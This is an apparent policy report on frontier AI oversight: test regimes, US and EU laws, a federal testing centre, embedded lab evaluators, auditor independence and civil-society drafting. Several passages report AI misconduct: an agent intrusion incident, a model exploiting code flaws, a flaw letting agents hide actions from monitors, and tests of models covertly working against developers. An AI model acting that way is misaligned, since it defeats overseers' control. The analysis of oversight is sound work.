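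The requirements are specific enough for an outsider to check. The 2024 version lists 31 risks and requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. None of the three American state laws sets a passing mark.

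But most of the 31 risks concern the content a model generates, such as incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and copyright infringement, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they would not have covered a research prototype.

In September 2025 TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and help with building weapons, but only as guidance.

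### Whether state power changes what labs do

Supporters of state-led design claim that labs comply with the state because they have to. The evidence for this is strongest where the state controls access to the market, as in China. Chinese chatbots decline to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, a restriction the companies had little commercial reason to add. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the rules took effect.

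The American disclosure laws have so far mainly changed the documents that labs publish. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major lab to describe how it planned to comply. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

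The timing suggests that the deadlines mattered, but it doesn't show which law mattered more, since the same documents can help a lab comply with both. The institute also found that some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework reflects practices it had followed for years. A fuller framework helps anyone checking a lab, but it isn't evidence that the lab tested a model more thoroughly or delayed a release.

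xAI's releases may offer a better test. A large developer that released a model above the compute threshold without the usual report, as xAI did with Grok 4, would now break S.B. 53. If xAI now publishes a report on time with every such model, the law has probably changed what it does.

It is too early to look for deeper effects. California's first summary of incidents is due from January 2027 and will be anonymised, so readers may not be able to tell which lab was involved in each incident. The attorney general doesn't appear to have brought a case under S.B. 53, although OpenAI has already been accused of violating it. The RAISE Act isn't yet in force, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028.

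### Keeping the law up to date

Legislation is slower than frontier AI development. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. A lab can release several generations of models in those 19 months.

Revising a law can take just as long. S.B. 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. It must also consider whether outsiders can check who is covered, which is currently hard. Anthropic prepared to comply with S.B. 53, yet none of the three models that CSIS counts above the threshold is Anthropic's.

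A regulator with its own rule-making power can move faster, as New York's new office may, but voters have less direct control over the rules. A government can also use that flexibility to loosen the rules.

### The federal testing centre

The US government's own AI evaluator has little money and no secure position. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

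CAISSI receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, spends 130 times as much. In April CAISSI's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute has run it since, alongside his own job.

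CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform, and Congress began asking why in August. This matters more than the change of name because campaign groups and rival labs can no longer compare such reports with what a developer says about its own model, which leaves the public with only the developer's account.

Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about this, so the claim rests on those two people. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, since a centre can gain influence over policy while losing the freedom to publish results that embarrass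 the administration.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if labs are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a lab can dismiss an evaluator it hired but not a government agency. This answer doesn't fit CAISSI very well, because its testing is also voluntary.

The White House has also put pressure on the states. In December 2025 President Trump ordered that a task force be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. S.B. 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A lab deciding how much to invest in complying with a state law has to consider whether the law will survive.

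### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off two models shows how quickly the federal government can act without a standard. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them.

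On 12 June the Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, placed both models under export controls, which TechCentral describes as a legal regime built for physical goods. American export law generally treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States, which is presumably why the order based its restrictions on users' nationality. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual public comment and court review, so an outside group would have had little chance of contesting the order.

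Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and showed that less capable models from rivals could do the same thing. It restored access after negotiating with the government, and said the process had no rules, protocol or playbook.

The episode is strong evidence that the state can secure compliance, since Anthropic obeyed the order overnight despite disagreeing with it. But the order gave other labs no standard to comply with. It apparently set no limit on a model's hacking ability and no test for safeguards, and it did not cover the rival models that Anthropic said had the same weakness. A lab that wanted to avoid similar treatment could improve its safeguards or stay on good terms with the administration. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the government now had "a standing policy tool" to use against any company that became inconvenient.

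An agency like the one Amodei proposes could have handled the same flaw under published rules, perhaps by giving Anthropic a deadline to fix it. But as with Hassabis's plan, a president could still use export controls instead, unless Congress restricted that power.

### Whether the faults come from public authority or from lack of capacity

Defenders of state-led design can reply that these failures come from a lack of capacity. A centre with $10 million and no permanent head would do poor work in any field, and its problems are weak evidence of what a well-run public agency could achieve. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which closed the Peach Bottom plant, had inspectors and clear powers.

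Britain's example supports part of this reply. By the Associated Press' comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISSI's budget, or roughly $80 million a year. If five labs of Tarnfield's size split that bill, each would pay $16 million, or less than 0.03% of its annual revenue. New York and Illinois have already chosen to charge large developers for the cost of oversight. This protects the regulator from some budget cuts, though it might also make officials reluctant to upset the companies that fund them.

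But the British institute relies on labs to submit their models voluntarily. When Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the institute could not compel it to, despite its larger budget. That year the US government had the power to shut down two models overnight but had given its testing centre very little money. Neither country combines well-funded evaluators with a legal right to examine a model before release.

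Political direction is harder to attribute to a lack of capacity. If the White House can dismiss CAISSI's director at will and keep the centre's findings private, doubling the budget would not prevent either. Congress could limit this control by law. It could give the director a fixed term, require the centre to publish each evaluation within a set number of days, and oblige any official who suspends a model to state which requirement the model failed.

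## Checking the labs: auditors, access and who pays

Even a well-funded government centre could examine only part of what a lab does, so most designs also rely on private verifiers. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, the White House Accord asks its signatories to use an outside auditor or evaluator, and the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers for the largest labs. How much such a check is worth depends on six choices:

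1. Who appoints the verifier?
2. Who pays it?
3. What may it see?
4. Whom may it speak to?
5. What may it publish?
6. What follows a bad finding?

Suppose again that the system monitoring Tarnfield's training runs was off for six weeks. A verifier that tests only the finished model won't notice. One that can read the monitoring logs will see the gap, but may take it for a planned upgrade unless it can ask the engineer who was on duty. If Tarnfield can strike that finding from the report as confidential, its customers never learn of the gap. And if nobody has to act on the report, Tarnfield can switch the monitor off again. A verifier that Tarnfield chose and pays might not have asked for the logs.

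### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on appointment and pay comes from western India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to pick its own auditor and pay it directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

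- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back and remeasured a random sample of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the old rules, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For particulates (dust and soot), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were more honest at the plants that hadn't hired them, so poor training or bad equipment can't explain most of the false reports.

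The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ) relative to the other plants. The average fall was modest, but most of it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violations.

The experiment changed appointment, pay and back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central fund might see a much smaller effect.

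### What carries over to a field with few verifiers

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since labs could pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, as ARI proposes.

Random assignment of verifiers is harder. Suppose only five organisations can assess a frontier model. If two already sell services to Tarnfield and a third has no biologists, only two are left to draw from, and the one chosen will probably be chosen again within a couple of years. But taking the choice away from the lab probably matters more than the randomness, so having a public official pick the verifier would secure much of the benefit.

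A verifier can depend on a lab for more than fees. It may want early access to models for its own research, or its staff may hope to work at the lab later. The field is so small that conflict-of-interest rules excluding everyone with such ties might leave nobody to do the work.

Back-checks would work well for some kinds of evidence about AI models. A second team could rerun a sample of the tests, provided the lab keeps the exact version of the model and the settings. If each test has a 20% chance of being rerun, the second team has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten misreported results. If only one result was misreported, that chance falls to 20%. Random back-checks are therefore likely to expose a habitually lenient verifier but could easily miss the single false result that let a dangerous model through. For this reason, the second team should rerun every test that decides whether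 a model crosses a threshold.

Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, and an auditor who reported a false number was plainly wrong. If a back-checker disagrees with a verifier that calls Tarnfield's safeguards "adequate", the two may just have different opinions. Until standards contain more pass/fail thresholds, back-checks of frontier audits will often end in arguments about judgement.

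### When self-policing improves conduct

American air pollution law offers evidence on what backing a check needs to be effective. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on industrial plants from 1993 to 2003 to find out when promises to self-police improved compliance.

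Plants were more likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of poor compliance, which had the most to fix, were less likely to follow through.

This evidence is observational, and regulators don't inspect at random. But it helps explain why the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme disappointed in its early years.

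The finding about threats is at most a weak reason to doubt the promises that labs made in September 2026, soon after the Hugging Face incident, because the threats in the study were aimed at particular plants, while the labs faced only the general prospect of new laws. The finding about surveillance is more relevant because no public body routinely inspects frontier labs, so an outside evaluator invited in by a lab would have to do the inspector's job as well as the auditor's.

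### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded evaluator works inside a lab, with some of the access that the lab's own staff have. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, makes the case for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, and it reveals little about how a lab monitors its models and responds to warnings. The argument holds even though Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator itself.

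Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it with "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can speak to |
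| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit lab | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models | Training runs, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

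OpenAI chose all four evaluators. It also approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that labs fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. A public body could do the screening instead, which would remove the suspicion that OpenAI was turning away its sharpest critics.

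Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it and its staff are taking no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offered payment to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. That last assurance is useful, but a lab can still put pressure on paid assessors if it can hire someone else next time.

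Goodfire's tie to OpenAI is more awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire turned the idea down. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work is closer to consultancy than to auditing.

OpenAI is offering auditors more material than outside testers usually get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions saved during training). Transluce can read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. It can also request more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. METR can set its own priorities within the training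 run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic, but Apollo's own announcement includes these terms.

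Zvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the main gap for anyone measuring compliance. All four concern how models behave or how well OpenAI can detect bad behaviour, so good results would not show whether OpenAI did what its safety framework requires.

California sued OpenAI the same week, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". None of the four assessors is responsible for checking that number. Transluce can ask a company for records but, unlike a court, cannot order it to hand them over.

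If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

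For example, an assessor trying to find out why on-call staff let the cyber evaluation continue after the June alert would want to read the messages they exchanged that day and speak to them privately.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from office gossip, but it lets the company decline to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI declined.

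Staff may be cautious anyway. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. He has a grievance, but he had also been the technical contact for the two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows better than most how these visits work.

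OpenAI has loosened its control over what outside assessors can publish. Its 2025 contracts required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and made the contract terms themselves confidential. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system, but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

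A larger gap in Transluce's terms is that it can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it controls its report. The prototype that drove the Hugging Face intrusion was one of these. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another internal model, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report, but the public would not hear of it.

OpenAI has not agreed to delay a training run or a release if an assessor objects. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding assessors may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a lab's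 decisions. The quickest improvement would be for OpenAI to let the assessors return, repeat the attack and publish whether it still works.

### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's programme

OpenAI tells its critics that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, says the company is giving "deep access" to its most sensitive tools and models.

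The reply is a fair defence of starting small. Six people from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months is a serious commitment, and OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. The reply is weaker as a defence of Altman's September promise, because an employee doesn't need a formal standard to read Slack. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI had not done what Altman promised by November.

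On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR staff have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

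The word "practices" is important because it means METR could publish a finding that Anthropic had not followed its own safety framework. None of OpenAI's four assessors has been asked to look into whether OpenAI has followed its own.

METR gets more access than Anthropic's other evaluators. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in the lowest. SecureBio needs approval to publish its review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters also reported that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks.

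Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it, but it still decides who qualifies. It gave METR access but withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. A lab that can choose its evaluators has some reason to prefer one it can dismiss.

### How much assurance this access can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company over a longer period and rely less on its unverified claims.

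Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with limited access, much like the outside testing that labs already arrange. Level 2 uses more non-public information and examines more of how the company works, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 3 requires stronger evidence. At Level 4, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which might be enough to support a treaty between rival states. The paper's many contributors include people from METR, Apollo and Transluce, so organisations that want to do this work helped to define it. The scale is still useful because it prevents labs from describing two weeks of testing in the same terms as a year-long investigation.

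OpenAI's November arrangements support Level 1. They are short, each covers a few questions about selected models or a single training run, and OpenAI decides what else the assessors may see. They go deeper technically than Level 1 usually does, since few outside testers have been able to read source code and raw chains of thought. But Transluce could conclude only something like "the tests we reviewed are good at detecting deception in these released models", not that OpenAI tests all its models properly.

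METR's access at Anthropic could support Level 2 if METR uses it to examine how the company runs its safety work as well as how its models behave. It could not support Level 4, because Anthropic withholds the architecture and could presumably end a voluntary arrangement at any time.

Auditors also need enough people and time to use their access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with full access, a team that size might still reach only Level 1.

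## Including civil society when standards are written

An auditor can check whether Tarnfield, the invented lab from the earlier examples, met a standard, but usually can't change what the standard requires. An outside group that wants a stricter risk threshold has to get involved before the drafters finish.

Drafters can include outside groups in five ways, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Open comment:** anyone can write in, and nobody has to answer.
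2. **Consultation with reasons owed:** the drafters must explain why they rejected a serious objection.
3. **A drafting seat:** the group helps to choose the wording.
4. **A voting bloc:** outside groups together hold a fixed share of the votes, however few of them there are.
5. **A veto:** the text can't pass without their consent.

The table gives rough estimates of what each would cost a small group for a standard that goes through three drafts in a year. The estimates are based on an employee costing $100,000 a year, or $400 per working day.

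| Way in | Staff time | Money | Technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open comment | 5 days | $2,000 | Enough to describe a harm |
| Consultation with reasons owed | 30 days | $12,000 | Enough to criticise a draft and suggest wording |
| Drafting seat | Half a post | $50,000 plus travel | Someone who has tested models |
| Voting bloc | Half a post, plus 20 days agreeing positions with allies | $58,000 plus travel | The same, though allies can share an expert |
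| Veto | Two posts | $200,000 | A model tester and a lawyer, to defend a refusal |

The last three figures are probably too low, because someone who can test frontier models could earn far more at a lab.

The newest American arrangements offer none of the five. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that executives and officials are settling the rules in private meetings, and that neither the White House Accord nor the labs' planned Standards Authority is democratically accountable.

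### What written comments achieve

In early 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what a national AI plan should contain. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that the office received over 8,700 comments. It did not have to answer them, so a small group could spend a week on its comment and never learn whether anyone had read it.

When American agencies make binding rules, they usually have to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared what commenters had asked for with how the final rules differed from the proposals, using more than 30 such rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. Businesses had more influence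 when they sent a larger share of the comments.

The study can't show that the agencies were wrong to listen to companies. Companies may have pointed out more errors because they knew how the rules would work in practice. Most of the rules were also obscure, and officials might pay more attention to campaign groups when the press covers a rule. The press often covers frontier AI, but rarely the details that decide how strict a standard is, such as how many attempts a model gets at a test.

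Comments can also come too late. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent about four-fifths of the formal comments. It had also been in touch with officials far more often than public-interest groups had before the agency published its proposals, so by the time a small group saw the text, the agency had already discussed it at length with the companies.

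### How the EU drafted its Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the largest attempt so far to include outsiders in writing a frontier AI standard. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they drafted the code.

| Date | Step | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
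| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and first consultation | |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 14 days |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 27 days, over Christmas |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 19 days |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, ten weeks late | |

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on the code. By the end, the AI Office had counted more than 1,400 stakeholders and 1,600 responses, according to its closing message, reproduced by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies.

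Labs made up only about 4% of participants, according to an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP by the lawyers Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, who thought labs should have more say. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, which argues that the drafters marginalised civil society, puts civil society at 11% and industry at nearly half. The Commission's page on the process gives no breakdown, so neither estimate is official. If both are right, most of the industry participants were not labs. They were probably trade associations and companies that build on labs' models, whose interests can differ from the labs'.

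For most participants the process was a consultation, although it looked like joint drafting. The chairs wrote the text, and everyone else commented. According to the official form for comments on the first draft, in the copy completed by ACT (2024), an app developers' association, the final Code should reflect submissions "as far as possible". This commitment did not include explaining why the chairs had rejected a particular comment.

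### Who had access to the drafters

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that labs could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while about 350 other organisations could not. Nearly half of the invited labs, fifteen in all, were American companies.

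The other organisations attended large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, though they could react with emojis. The deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion arrived. The European Writers' Council never received a list of participants, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

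The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) confirms that the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the lab workshops with all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never arrived. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

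Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own page on the process, which describes the labs' workshops as additional to the main meetings. The labs were due to have their fourth round of workshops by late March 2025.

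Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had better access, as the campaign groups had said. Access probably mattered more than numbers because participants did not vote. They had to persuade thirteen people, and a lab's engineers could explain to those people at length why a test wouldn't work.

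Padova and Thess make a more serious case for giving labs a larger role. Labs have to follow the Code, know how the technology works, and can refuse to sign a text they find unworkable. The two lawyers also rely on the AI Act. Article 56, quoted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allows the AI Office to invite labs "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and others "may support the process". But the article also requires the AI Office to aim for a code that takes due account of everyone's interests, including those of "affected persons".

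The argument from expertise is convincing on questions such as how long an evaluation takes or whether a safeguard slows a model down. It is much weaker on how much risk the public should accept, because a lab's engineers know no more about that than anyone else and their employer profits from a higher limit.

Both sides were uneasy about the consultancies that supported the AI Office. One, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. In June 2025 the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). A public management professor told them that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. The risk was greater because the consultants reportedly summarised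 written comments for the drafters, so the chairs might have seen a small group's argument only as a line in a summary. Padova and Thess had already warned against letting consultants screen comments.

### Following one risk through the drafts

The Code's treatment of discrimination is the clearest evidence of whose comments changed it. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that labs would have to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft each asked for it to become optional, in identical wording. In the third draft, the chairs moved it to a list of risks for "potential consideration". A lab would need to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

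Civil society groups protested in an open letter, and so did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that these members accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" a law legislators had agreed on. The final Code restored part of what the critics wanted, but discrimination is still not among the four risks that labs must always assess.

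This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the companies got the text changed substantially and that the protests reversed part of that change. The chairs had a legal reason for the change, since the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, and much simpler software can also discriminate. Because the chairs did not have to answer individual comments, outsiders can't tell whether the companies persuaded the chairs or merely agreed with them.

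The protests may also have worked because elected politicians joined in, and a small group with no allies in parliament might have achieved nothing. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

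The requirement for outside evaluation, by contrast, survived the labs' objections, perhaps because several of the chairs were researchers who saw its value. After the third draft, the lobby group DOT Europe complained to Euronews (2025) that compulsory outside risk assessment "unfortunately remains", although the Act did not require it. The human rights group WITNESS complained that the same draft had retreated from outside evaluation as the default. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS calls the final Code more balanced than the earlier drafts but still thinks the drafters put companies' interests first.

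"Civil society" also covers groups with different priorities. The four risks that labs must always assess include loss of control and help with building weapons, the main concerns of AI safety organisations. Groups working on discrimination and other rights issues lost most. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the final Code reflects most of the Partnership's recommendations, but large technology companies founded the organisation, so this is weak evidence that independent groups had influence.

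### The last three months

Written comments on the third draft closed on 30 March 2025, more than three months before the final text appeared. STM, an association of academic publishers that was still waiting to see the copyright provisions, reported in *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content* that the AI Office negotiated directly with labs during that time to win their support. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) went further in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claiming that a few leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version. They were well informed but not neutral, since Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and Oueslati works for a non-profit that campaigned for a strong Code.

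According to Nemitz and Oueslati, the labs had so much leverage because some officials judged the Code's success by how many large companies signed it. Each company could therefore use its signature to bargain. This gave the labs something close to a veto, while civil society was only consulted. Still, the Code went ahead without Meta, which refused to sign.

The only threat a campaign group could make was to leave, and Reporters Without Borders left. Others feared that their presence would make a weak text look legitimate, but stayed because they thought the text would be even weaker without them. Staying strained groups that had only one or two people following the whole process. General comments fell from 354 on the first draft to about 229 on the second and 158 on the third. Some participants probably switched to the separate forms for each working group, but fatigue likely explains part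 of the decline.

Several easy changes would have helped. The AI Office could have published the workshop minutes, circulated each draft a week before the deadline for speaking requests, and shown the final negotiating text to everyone at once. The most useful change would have been a public table listing each substantial objection beside the chairs' answer. If each of the 354 submissions raised three objections and each answer took half an hour, the table would have taken about 530 hours, or roughly a week's work for each of the thirteen chairs.

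A seat in a more formal body would not have solved the problem by itself. Members of the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act take part in drafting and voting, but only 9% of them come from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). With so few members, civil society can raise objections but will usually lose a vote.

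### Equal votes in forest certification

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, writes standards for responsible forestry. Companies that pass an independent audit can put its label on their wood. Its members belong to an economic, an environmental or a social chamber. Each chamber has a fixed third of the votes, divided equally between members from richer and poorer countries.

Suppose a standards body has 60 companies, 20 environmental groups and 10 social groups as members. With one vote per member, the companies would hold two-thirds of the votes, enough to win every time. If each of the three groups instead has its own chamber with an equal share of the votes, the companies hold one-third. If another 60 companies then join, each company's vote carries half the weight, and the other members' votes are unaffected. A motion also needs a majority in every chamber, so 11 of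 the 20 environmental groups could block a proposal that all the companies supported.

Each chamber therefore has a veto in practice. The FSC's rules also give Indigenous peoples a narrower veto, because a company needs their free and informed consent before it manages forest on their land.

This arrangement led to rules that companies would probably not have adopted alone. In 2014 members voted to protect most of the large, undisturbed forest areas inside certified concessions. Greenpeace had promoted the motion, which needed the support of the timber companies' chamber to pass. The effect on forests is less certain. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018) found no detectable reduction in deforestation from FSC certification in Mexico. Greenpeace International gave up its membership in 2018 because it no longer thought the label protected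 forests reliably.

Companies that disliked the FSC's rules could also leave or never join. In 1994 the American paper industry's trade association created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, which at first did not require outside audits. European forest owners set up another label in 1999, now called PEFC, which endorses national schemes and covers considerably more forest than the FSC.

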